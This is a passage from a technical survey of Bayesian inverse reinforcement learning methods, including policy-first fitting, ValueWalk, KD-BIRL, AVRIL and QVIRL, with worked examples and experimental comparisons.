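The policy-first version drops C and w_R and fits w_Q directly, so one weight vector defines both the action values and the Boltzmann policy. The observer doesn't need to plan, know the transition probabilities or list reward functions. The original policy-first method had to search for every reward function that made a policy nearly optimal, but this version uses a single value function instead.

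Tossou and Dimitrakakis search only for the most probable weights, not a posterior over them. They also tried priors that favour a few large weights but found no improvement. The density of the Dirichlet prior they describe for w_Q grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so the posterior has no finite peak and the search is ill-posed. Sampling from the posterior would avoid that problem. Later methods calculate full posteriors over action values.

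### Blackjack, a gridworld and noughts and crosses

Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared both versions with seven other methods, all of which used information about the environment that the new methods did not have. The number of demonstrations ranged from 10 to 10,000 games or episodes.

The blackjack task has 201 states and two actions. The programs used 14 reward features, built from the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player held a usable ace. Repeating these features for each action gives 28 action-value weights. The demonstrator played optimally. Over 200 runs, the reward-first version produced the best policies, ahead of a method by Levine and colleagues that builds its own features. Both new versions also took much less computing time than the rival methods. Some rival methods produced policies that always took another card, even after 10,000 games. The paper is inconsistent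 about the original Rothkopf–Dimitrakakis sampler, including it among these failures in one sentence and describing it as improving with more data in another.

The gridworld had 32 by 32 cells, five actions and a 30% chance that a move failed. Ten episodes of eight steps can cover at most 80 of the 1,024 cells, so separate counts for each cell would leave at least 92% of the grid at the prior. The 64 features, which mostly record whether a coordinate is below some threshold, reduce the problem to 320 action-value weights. With little data, the policy-first version did slightly better than every other method, but there were only ten runs, so the difference may not mean much. With 10,000 episodes, each cell has about 78 recorded steps on average, and features matter less.

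In noughts and crosses, the demonstrator chose at random among moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent. Both versions learned never to lose to a perfect opponent. Against a random opponent, they did better than the demonstrator, while the method by Levine and colleagues failed completely. Tossou and Dimitrakakis explain that their methods allow for a suboptimal demonstrator and are designed to infer its true reward.

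That explanation is doubtful for the policy-first version, which never estimates a reward function. More likely, the demonstrator was indifferent between several safe moves. Among those moves, the fitted weights would favor the ones with features that usually went with the demonstrator's choices, and some of those features, such as having two marks in a line, also help to beat a weak player.

### From imitation to rewards

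With flat priors, the policy-first version is the same calculation as softmax classification, a standard method for predicting a category from features, with actions as the categories. Calling the scores "action values" does not change what the program fits. Choosing the highest-scoring action can remove some of the demonstrator's random mistakes, but the same can be done with any classifier. The program goes beyond imitation only if the observer adds something, such as a prior that treats the weights as values, or transition probabilities that turn the values into rewards.

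*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this relationship precise for an agent that values randomness as well as reward. For such an agent, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. Suppose the reward for each action is ln π(a | s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. The exponentials then add up to 1 in every state, so every state has a value of 0 and the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The Boltzmann policy for this reward function is exactly the demonstrator's policy, so learning to imitate the demonstrator perfectly also yields one reward function that fits.

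This reward function is also sufficient for comparing policies in the same environment. The paper proves that it gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward function, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. If someone builds a wall across the gridworld, the transition probabilities change and this guarantee no longer holds, so the observer needs an extra assumption to choose among the reward functions that fit.

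The paper's method, GenPQR, lets the user supply that assumption by fixing the average reward in each state under some chosen distribution over actions. For example, doing nothing might have a reward of 0 everywhere. GenPQR then works in two stages:

1. Train a classifier to estimate ln π(a | s).
2. Use regression to estimate the long-run value of this quantity under the chosen distribution over actions, and convert the result into rewards.

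Each stage of GenPQR can use ordinary features or neural networks. In simulations with 200 demonstrations and a do-nothing action that made up 16% of the steps, GenPQR estimated rewards with a mean squared error of 0.91. An earlier method, DeepPQR, had an error of 2.60 using the same estimated policy. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common do-nothing action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The gap was largest with 40 actions, where DeepPQR's error rose above 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR relies on steps where the agent did nothing, which become rare when there are many alternatives, while GenPQR learns from every step.

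Both stages depend on the logarithm of an action's probability, which is hard to estimate when the demonstrator rarely takes that action. One term in GenPQR's error bound grows in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. Rewards are therefore hard to learn from an expert who almost never makes a mistake. The method also returns a single reward function rather than a posterior.

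### Priors that favour simple policies

A policy prior can generalise by using features or by favouring simple policies. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, 2010) applies the second approach to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. The learner explores on its own, observing some rewards, and also watches an expert.

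One policy prior represents the expert's policy as a finite-state controller, which is always in one of several nodes. Each node gives probabilities for the next action, and each new observation determines the probabilities of moving to another node. The policy "go east until you reach a wall, then go south" needs two nodes, however large the grid. The prior allows any number of nodes but favours policies that spend most of their time in a few.

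To link policies and rewards, Doshi-Velez and colleagues multiply this prior by a factor that depends on the policy's value:

p(π | M) ∝ g(π) × exp(V(π | M))

In this formula, g is the prior over policies, and V(π | M) is the value of policy π in a possible world M, which includes the rewards. If two policies are equally simple and their values differ by 2, the better one is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The formula scores a whole policy at once, while the Boltzmann model scores each action separately.

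They tested the approach on ten standard problems, and the table gives cumulative rewards for six of them. All three learners used a prior that favours simple worlds, but only the last also used a prior that favours simple policies.

| Problem | States | No expert data | Expert data | Expert data and policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | −2,200 | −1,400 | −220 |
| Shuttle | 8 | −53 | 79 | 51 |
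| Gridworld | 26 | −2,000 | −620 | 460 |
| Beach | 100 | 190 | 140 | 190 |
| Tag | 870 | −16,000 | −6,900 | −3,500 |
| Image search | 16,321 | −7,800 | −5,300 | −3,900 |

The learner in the last column did better than the one with expert data alone in nine of the ten problems. Some of this gain may come from a better sampler, because that learner also alternated between updating worlds and policies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also tested a policy prior without expert data or any other extra data, in a separate gridworld with irrelevant coloured squares. The learner with the prior learned faster than the one without it.

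### Starting from a reference policy

A similar formula for individual actions is now common in reinforcement learning:

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(β Q(s, a)) / Z(s)

The reference policy, π_ref, describes what the agent tends to do regardless of its current goal, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the best policy for an agent that is penalized for departing from the reference policy. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the matching action values, which also depend on the reference policy because they include the penalties the agent expects later. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula reduces to a Boltzmann policy.

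*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives the same trade-off by treating the reference policy as a prior and high return as evidence. When β is near 0, the agent closely follows the reference policy. As β grows, it approaches the best behaviour available, but it never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

A reference policy changes what the observer can learn from each step. In the earlier example with a northern and an eastern goal, a first step north raised the posterior for the northern goal from 0.50 to 0.82. Suppose the observer knows the agent habitually goes north 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time. With the same action values and β = 10, a step north has a probability of 0.92 under the northern goal and 0.51 under the eastern one, so it raises the posterior for the northern goal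 only to 0.64. A step east, against the agent's habit, would raise the posterior for the eastern goal to 0.92.

A reference policy also addresses the problem with counts. If the policy uses features, the observer can start its prediction for an unseen state from what people usually do in similar states, instead of from 1/4 for each action. The observer still has to allow for surprises. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out.

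Recent work uses this form to learn rewards. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains models to reason from demonstrations, writes the policy as a reference policy multiplied by the exponential of a learned reward. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) defines a reward relative to a pretrained model in the same way, so that it can be reused with other pretrained models. Reusing the reward only makes sense if it captures the goal and leaves the model's existing habits in the reference policy.

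Demonstrations alone cannot separate the reference policy from the reward. A reference policy identical to the demonstrator's behaviour, combined with a reward of zero, fits any record as well as the true explanation does. Features do not help if both parts use the same ones. Suppose the reference policy is a softmax with weights θ and the action values have weights w. The demonstrations then depend on the weights only through θ + βw, so the observer cannot tell how much of the sum is habit. The policy-first version of Tossou and Dimitrakakis would estimate this sum.

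*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) states the same limitation and requires the user to specify the reference policy. In its experiments on simulated robots, replacing a uniform reference policy with one that varied by state helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Watching the same person pursue several goals known to differ would provide more information, because the person's habits would stay the same while the goals changed. Even then, the observer could learn only how the action values differ between tasks, and could not distinguish what the person valued equally in all of them from habit.

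## Inferring action values to avoid repeated planning

To score a reward function, the observer needs rewards for the prior and action values for the likelihood. PolicyWalk proposes the rewards and then finds the action values by planning. It is much easier to propose action values and calculate the rewards that would produce them.

### The inverse Bellman equation

Value iteration needs many sweeps because the unknown action values appear on both sides of its update. Once they have converged, each one equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the best next action, a relationship called the Bellman equation. An observer who already has the action values can rearrange it to get the reward directly:

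r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′), with the sum over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′

Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B and can either stay or switch. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, every other choice gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table shows how to recover these rewards from the action values.

| Action | Action value | Implied reward |
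|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Stay in B | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Switch from B to A | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |

Calculating each reward from the action values takes one line of arithmetic. Calculating action values from rewards requires repeated sweeps of value iteration. Starting from zero, value iteration gives staying in B a value of 1 after one sweep, 1.9 after two and 6.5 after ten. It needs 66 sweeps to get within 0.01 of the correct value, 10.

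The observer can propose any action values. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a short proof that every set of action values is optimal for exactly one reward function. The values satisfy the Bellman equation for the rewards calculated from them, and that equation has only one solution because value iteration converges to the same values from any starting point. *IQ-Learn* (2021) and *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) prove similar results for the values of a fixed policy.

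However, most proposals imply strange rewards. If the observer raises only the value of staying in B, from 10 to 11, the implied reward for staying in B rises to 1.1, but the implied reward for switching from A to B falls from 0 to −0.9. Changing the best action value in one state affects the implied reward of every action that leads there. The prior over rewards then determines how plausible the proposal is.

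### How ValueWalk samples

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues turned this equation into an MCMC method called ValueWalk. For a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, each step works as follows:

1. Propose new action values for all states and actions.
2. Calculate the rewards they imply.
3. Find the prior density of those rewards and correct it for the change of variables.
4. Calculate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations from the action values.
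5. Multiply the results of the last two steps, and use the product to accept or reject the proposal.

Each accepted set of action values comes with a set of rewards, and these rewards are samples from the posterior over reward functions.

The correction in the third step is necessary because equal-sized regions of action values can correspond to regions of rewards of very different sizes. The corrected prior is

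p(Q) = p(r) × det(I − γP)

Here P contains the probability of moving from each state and action to each next state and its best action. The determinant is the factor by which the equation scales the volume of a small region of action values when it converts them to rewards. If staying is the best action in both A and B, the reward for staying in each state is 0.1 times its action value. A square of these action values one unit wide then becomes a square of rewards 0.1 units wide, so the determinant is 0.01. In the table above, staying is the best action only in B, so the determinant is 0.1. Without the correction, the sampler would give solutions where staying is best in both states ten times too much weight relative to solutions like the one in the table.

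Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. Their program replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average to make the calculation smooth. This makes the determinant formula approximate, because the weights change with the action values.

Because every step is ordinary arithmetic, the program can also calculate the gradient of the posterior and use it to choose proposals. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the current action values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lower where the values are more probable. The ball gets a random push and rolls, so it can move much further than one of PolicyWalk's small steps and still reach plausible values.

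### Timings against PolicyWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues first tested ValueWalk on a three-by-three gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner, the top right corner ends the walk with a reward of 10, and the cell between them has a reward of −30. From 50 recorded steps, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced posteriors that did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards.

In the posterior, the goal's reward could be positive or slightly negative, but it was negative only when the rewards of other cells were negative too. An agent might head for the exit because it is valuable or because everywhere else is unpleasant.

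The next table gives the time in seconds per effective sample. Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so the effective sample count is the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. The middle row is a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients but still requires planning.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
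| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take nearly three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Using gradients alone would reduce the three days to about five hours, so most of the remaining saving comes from working with action values.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues later used ValueWalk as the reference for judging faster methods. They generated 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds with rewards drawn from the prior, and gave ValueWalk five demonstrations of up to five steps in each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of states, so its uncertainty was about right. Because the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model with the β that ValueWalk assumed, this tests only the sampler, not the model.

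### Where ValueWalk becomes impractical

ValueWalk's time per sample hardly rose between 36 and 144 states, but it can't stay nearly flat as the number of states keeps growing. With 10,000 states and four actions, the sampler has to explore 40,000 dimensions. Calculating the determinant by a standard method would take tens of trillions of steps, and the program would have to repeat the calculation whenever the best actions changed.

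For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs action values. It calculates the rewards implied by those values at a chosen set of points and scores them under a Gaussian process prior. This version leaves out the determinant, so it samples from an approximation to the posterior.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues tested ValueWalk on simulated versions of three control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Learning used only states from recorded demonstrations, without access to a simulator. With 15 demonstrations, both ValueWalk and AVRIL, a faster neural-network method, came close to the demonstrator's performance. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to do so, and its predictions on unseen demonstrations improved steadily with more data.

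Sampling took 2 to 19 hours per run, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Even the largest network, used for the spacecraft, had only two layers of 24 units, or roughly 900 parameters. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues write that MCMC methods struggle beyond small environments, and they used ValueWalk as a reference only in gridworlds.

Continuous actions require further computation, because calculating the likelihood involves comparing each recorded action with all the alternatives. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues suggest evaluating a sample of actions instead, which works when an action consists of one or two numbers. For a robot arm with six joints, even ten settings per joint would give a million actions to evaluate in every recorded state.

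ValueWalk is also less suitable when a few features determine the reward. If three weights set the rewards of 100 cells, almost every set of action values implies rewards that no choice of weights could produce. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ValueWalk for a gridworld with a separate random reward in every state but PolicyWalk for one with more structure, possibly for this reason. When the reward depends only on the state, one can sample one value per state instead of one per action, but there is no equally simple fix for rewards built from features.

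The same paper shows how the computational burden can return when demonstrations arrive one at a time. Its learner requested a new demonstration, then reran the sampler from the beginning, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples.

### What ValueWalk needs to know about transitions

The inverse Bellman equation averages over next states, so the exact version of ValueWalk needs the transition probabilities. With only a simulator, the observer can approximate this by sampling several next states and averaging their values. Without a simulator, the observer can use the single next state recorded after each action. This is exact when transitions are deterministic, but otherwise it can distort the posterior.

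Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that an estimate from a single next state is correct on average but becomes biased when squared. This matters for ValueWalk because a Gaussian prior depends on the square of the reward. Suppose an action has no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or one worth 0. At γ = 0.9 its value is 4.5, so a single record implies a reward of either −4.5 or 4.5. These average to zero, the correct reward, but under a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each has a density about 25,000 times lower than zero does. The sampler would therefore favour action values that make the two next states look more alike than they are.

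An observer with only recorded steps also learns little about rewards outside those steps. In the three-by-three gridworld, the demonstrators walked around the dangerous cell. An observer who knows the transitions can infer that this cell is probably bad, because it lies on the shortest route to the goal. Without the transitions, the observer can't infer a reward for the cell and falls back on the prior.

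A fully Bayesian alternative samples the transition probabilities together with the action values. The transition probabilities then vary between samples, so they no longer cancel out of the likelihood, and each recorded move is evidence about them. This accounts for uncertainty about the environment but gives the sampler many more dimensions to explore.

### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

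The observer can also avoid planning during inference by using records of demonstrators whose goals are already known. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of clinicians whose notes state their goals. The observer has many demonstrations from training tasks with known goals and only a few from a new task with an unknown reward function.

Their method, kernel-density Bayesian IRL, estimates the likelihood of a new reward function from the behaviour of demonstrators with similar ones:

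p(s, a | r) ≈ Σ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) K′(r; rⱼ) / Σ K′(r; rⱼ), with both sums over the training records j

K measures how close a training record is to the observed state and action, and K′ measures how close its reward function is to the candidate. Both are Gaussian functions of distance.

The mud example shows how this can replace planning. Suppose demonstrators go straight 80% of the time in a training task with a penalty of 0, and 30% of the time in one with a penalty of 0.25. To score a penalty of 0.1, the observer averages these percentages, weighting each by how close its penalty is to 0.1. With a kernel 0.1 wide, the estimate is 63%, almost the same as the 62% that planning would give. But for a penalty of 1, the estimate is 30%, because 0.25 is the nearest training penalty, while planning would give about 0.05%.

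The range of training tasks therefore matters a great deal. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to reward functions that lead to the correct behaviour, but only as both sets of demonstrations grow without limit and if the training reward functions cover the space of possible reward functions. Their experiments used two to four training reward functions.

The Gaussian kernel makes this restriction especially severe. The formula depends only on differences between the candidate's squared distances to the training reward functions, so the candidate's squared length cancels. With k training reward functions, the likelihood can therefore depend on at most k − 1 linear combinations of the unknown rewards, however many demonstrations there are.

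### Gridworlds and the need for features

The smallest experiment used a two-by-two gridworld with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each of the two training reward functions rewarded one of the first two cells. Mandyam and colleagues report that their method's posterior was more concentrated around the true rewards than the posteriors from the original Bayesian IRL method and AVRIL. But by their formula, the two training tasks provide information only about the difference between the first two cells' rewards. With the uniform prior they describe, the posterior for the fourth cell, the goal, should have stayed uniform, so the reported result is hard to explain.

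In a five-by-five gridworld, the method had to infer 25 rewards using three training reward functions. An agent that followed the posterior mean would still have gone to the correct corner, but the estimates for some other cells were wrong. Mandyam and colleagues concluded that the kernel estimate struggles with so many rewards. Three training reward functions can constrain only two combinations of the 25 rewards.

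They therefore switched to rewards that are weighted sums of features. In a ten-by-ten gridworld, they used the agent's two coordinates as features, which reduced 100 rewards to two weights. The method recovered the signs and relative sizes of the weights in both tests. In one test, both true weights were 1 and the prior was centred on 0.5 for each, so it already had the signs and ratio right. The other test is better evidence because its true weights were −1 and 1 and its prior was centred on zero.

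A kernel estimate also needs less data in fewer dimensions. By the usual formula, halving the typical error takes about 11 times as much data in three dimensions and about 23,000 times as much in 25.

The hardest task was a simulation of sepsis treatment, with 46 measurements of each patient. A neural network compressed the measurements and the treatment into three features, and the four training reward functions were just enough to constrain three weights. With fewer than 1,000 recorded steps from the new task, the method's reward functions led to policies at least as good as AVRIL's in four tests. Giving AVRIL a prior based on the training rewards did not remove the advantage.

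Kernel-density Bayesian IRL doesn't need the transition probabilities during inference, but the training tasks must have the same transitions as the new task and should start in similar states. The formula estimates how often a demonstrator visits a state as well as what they do there, so a demonstrator who starts in an unusual state may appear to have an unusual goal.

If the training records come from real experts, the observer never has to plan. The sepsis experiments had no such records, so Mandyam and colleagues trained a policy for every training reward function. Covering more of the reward space would mean training more policies. Each likelihood calculation also compares every step in the new records with every step in the training records, so 1,000 new steps and 100,000 training steps would require 100 million comparisons for each reward function the sampler tries.

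### Reusing the consequences of a policy

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can plan less often by storing what a policy leads to. The successor features of an action, Ψ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature after the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy π. The action value is then

Q^π(s, a) = Ψ^π(s, a) · w

In the mud example, the straight path's successor features are 0.729 for the goal and 0.9 for mud. The observer can multiply these by any weights and add the results to get the path's value without planning.

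*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses successor features in Bayesian IRL for demonstrators who know something the learner doesn't. In one task, gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind the other. The demonstrator knows which is which and goes straight to the gold, while the learner should listen at the doors first. The successor features depend on where the tiger is, but the reward weights are the same wherever it is.

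### Why the best policy still depends on the weights

Successor features describe one policy, but the Boltzmann likelihood needs the values of the best policy for each set of weights. Suppose the walker in the mud example is one step before the two routes divide. If it later goes straight, stepping forward is worth 0.656 − 0.81w, where w is the mud penalty. This is correct for a penalty of 0.1. For a penalty of 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, but the walker could take the detour and earn 0.53. The observer would undervalue the step because the stored features describe the straight route.

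The best route changes at a penalty of 0.154. The two routes have the same value there, but the successor features of the best policy jump from 0.729 of goal and 0.9 of mud to 0.590 of goal and no mud. *The Policy Cliff* proves that such jumps are a general problem, because when two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can change the best policy. The optimal action values have no such jumps, so they are easier to store for all weights than the features of the best policy.

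Vuorio and colleagues deal with this by learning the features and the weights together. They first train the features only on demonstrations, where the next action is the one the demonstrator chose and does not depend on w. They then add simulator data, where the next action is the best one under the current weights. Because the features must now adjust as the weights change, the program updates the features faster than the weights. The program still plans, but it spreads the planning over the whole search instead of starting again for each candidate.

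The program finds the most probable weights and fits a Gaussian distribution around them, a technique called the Laplace approximation. It computes the width of this Gaussian from the successor features of a single policy, so the width doesn't reflect how the best policy would change with other weights. In the mud example, nearly all of the posterior after 100 choices lay below the switching point. With ten choices, more than a fifth of the distribution would lie above 0.154, where the stored features describe the wrong route for any earlier step.

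The method needs a simulator and reward features chosen or learned beforehand, but not explicit transition probabilities. In the experiments, Vuorio and colleagues also gave the program the exact posterior over the hidden information, such as where the tiger was. Agents trained on the inferred rewards behaved well in small environments and in a gridworld presented as an image, provided the designer supplied a sensible prior for the penalty for exploring. The experiments tested whether the agents learned to explore, but did not compare planning time with other Bayesian methods.

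## Neural networks that approximate the posterior

MCMC methods such as ValueWalk draw samples from the posterior one after another, and large problems require too many samples. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain in *Variational Inference*, the user chooses a family of simple distributions, such as all Gaussians, and a program searches for the member closest to the posterior.

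### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

The program measures closeness by the KL divergence, but it can't compute the divergence from a posterior it doesn't know. It relies on an identity that holds for any distribution q over reward functions:

ln p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(r | D))

ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D | r)] − KL(q ‖ p(r))

E_q means the average over reward functions drawn from q. The evidence p(D) does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) brings q closer to the posterior. The ELBO contains only the likelihood and the prior, both of which the observer has. Its likelihood term is higher when q gives more weight to reward functions that explain the demonstrations, and its KL term keeps q close to the prior.

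In the mud example, 100 choices gave an estimate of about 0.10 for the penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q is a Gaussian centred on 0.10 whose width the program has to choose. The table shows how far the log likelihood, approximated as a parabola, falls below its peak on average.

| Standard deviation of q | Average fall in log likelihood | KL divergence from the prior | Total |
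|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 4.11 | 4.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 4.72 |

The best width is 0.02, which matches the posterior's width. Without the KL term, q would shrink to a single point. A program can follow the gradient of this total for thousands of parameters at once, using a small batch of data at each step.

In return, the observer gives up MCMC's guarantee of approaching the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference can do no better than the closest member of the chosen family. Blei and colleagues also warn that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior's variance. Suppose two unknown rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If they are independent under q, the best fit gives each a standard deviation of only 0.44.

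In large domains, q is usually a neural network that takes a state and returns a mean and a variance. The number of parameters then depends on the size of the network instead of the number of states. *MAVRL* (2026) uses this technique to learn rewards from several types of human feedback, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar objective to learn a distribution over rewards.

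### AVRIL's two networks

Variational inference still requires planning. To average the log likelihood over q, the program has to find the action values for each reward function it draws. It also has to calculate how those action values would change if q changed, which means differentiating through the whole planning calculation.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a method called Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). One network returns the mean and variance of the reward. Another returns a single action value, Q, for each action. The program trains both networks together to maximise

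Σ [ln p(a | s) − KL(q(r(s, a)) ‖ p(r(s, a))) + λ ln q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′))], with the sum over recorded steps

Here p(a | s) is the Boltzmann policy for the action-value network, and s′ and a′ are the demonstrator's next state and action. The term ln p(a | s) alone would give ordinary behavioural cloning. The expression Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) is the reward that the action values imply for that step. The term containing this expression penalises disagreement between the two networks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a soft version of the Bellman equation because the networks can still disagree.

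AVRIL needs no transition probabilities, simulator or planning. Chan and van der Schaar call the joint training "theoretically suspect" because a set of action values corresponds to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution over reward functions. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL's objective to training one language model from another, notes that the likelihood no longer depends on the reward, although the ELBO requires it to. Only the λ term connects the likelihood to the reward.

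The original experiments mainly used hospital records, which gave patients' conditions and treatments at one-day intervals. The demonstrators were doctors in intensive care. In one task, the program predicted whether a patient would go on a ventilator, and in another it also predicted antibiotic treatment. AVRIL had higher accuracy and average precision than behavioural cloning and four other methods in both tasks. A policy trained only on AVRIL's inferred rewards did nearly as well. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose when the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense.

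AVRIL also reached the demonstrator's performance on three simulated control tasks with at most 15 demonstrations, though not always as quickly as specialised imitation methods. In a gridworld, its reward estimates were least certain in the cells that the demonstrator rarely visited.

These results showed that the method could imitate well and learn plausible rewards in domains too large for earlier Bayesian methods, but not that its intervals had the right width. Chan and van der Schaar left earlier Bayesian methods out of the comparison because those methods would have required training a network thousands of times.

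### Why AVRIL's posterior is too narrow

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues later compared AVRIL's posterior with ValueWalk's in a three-by-three gridworld. To make the comparison fair, they gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and trained it on every state. The prior on each reward had a standard deviation of 66, and ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64 in the states where AVRIL did worst. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. Its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states with λ = 0.2, and below 0.001 in eight states with λ = 0.5.

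A short calculation with AVRIL's objective shows why λ matters so much. Suppose the action values imply a reward of 0 for some step, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The variance that maximises the objective is then 1 − λ. The standard deviation is 0.95 at λ = 0.1, 0.71 at λ = 0.5 and 0.32 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 or above, it shrinks to zero, because narrowing the distribution keeps making the implied reward more likely, and the KL term is too weak to offset this. The collapse in the three-by-three gridworld followed the same pattern at a lower λ.

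In this calculation, the best variance does not depend on the amount of evidence. If the same step occurred a thousand times, every term would be a thousand times larger and the best variance would still be 1 − λ. AVRIL's standard deviation therefore doesn't measure how much the demonstrations reveal.

The underlying problem is that AVRIL's action-value network represents only one set of action values, and so only one explanation of the behaviour at a time. The true posterior has to cover very different explanations, such as a valuable exit and unpleasant surroundings, but the λ term pulls the reward distribution towards the rewards for the one the network represents.

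### QVIRL's distribution over action values

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues therefore designed Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. QVIRL learns a distribution over the optimal action values. Like ValueWalk, it then uses the inverse Bellman equation to compute rewards from these values, so it doesn't need a second network that must be kept consistent with the first.

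For each state and action, the network returns three things: a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, which is a list of four numbers in most of the experiments. The embeddings determine how strongly any two action values are correlated:

Cov(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) = σᵢ σⱼ k(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The kernel k is 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Any set of action values then has a joint Gaussian distribution.

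The covariances are essential because demonstrations provide more information about the differences between action values than about the values themselves. Adding 10 to every action value in a state doesn't change the Boltzmann policy there. Suppose two action values each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.995. The observer is very uncertain about each value, but the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of only 1.

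The same applies to rewards. For a move to a single known state, the variance of the implied reward is

σ_R² = σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ² σ_V²

V′ is the value of the next state, and σ_V is its standard deviation. If σ_Q and σ_V are both 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward has a standard deviation of 13.5 when Q and V′ are independent, but only 1.7 when their correlation is 0.99.

A Gaussian cannot represent a lopsided posterior or one with two peaks. In the three-by-three gridworld, ValueWalk's samples of the state values were close to Gaussian. Its samples of the rewards were visibly less Gaussian, and for many rewards they had a longer tail on the negative side. QVIRL roughly matched their means and variances.

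### The maximum over actions

The value of the next state is the highest of its action values, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables A and B, the mean of the maximum has an exact formula:

E[max(A, B)] = μ_A Φ(α) + μ_B Φ(−α) + d φ(α)

Here d is the standard deviation of A − B, α is (μ_A − μ_B)/d, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The variance has a similar formula. With more than two actions, the program finds the maximum of two, treats the result as Gaussian, and repeats this with the result and each remaining action in turn.

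Max-mean, an option that needs less computation, uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. The table compares the two methods for a state with four actions whose values are independent, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Mean of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.03 | 0.70 |
| Clark | 6.03 | 0.69 |
| Max-mean | 5.00 | 1.00 |

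At γ = 0.9, max-mean would make the reward for moving to this state 0.93 too high. The error disappears when one action is clearly the best. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues found that max-mean worked well in most cases and recommend starting with it because it is easier to program.

In *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, Hennig (2009) found that the Gaussian fit in Clark's method is good when one variable dominates or all are nearly identical, but poor when the true distribution of the maximum has several peaks or is strongly skewed. This could happen in IRL when the observer knows most action values well but has almost no evidence about one of them.

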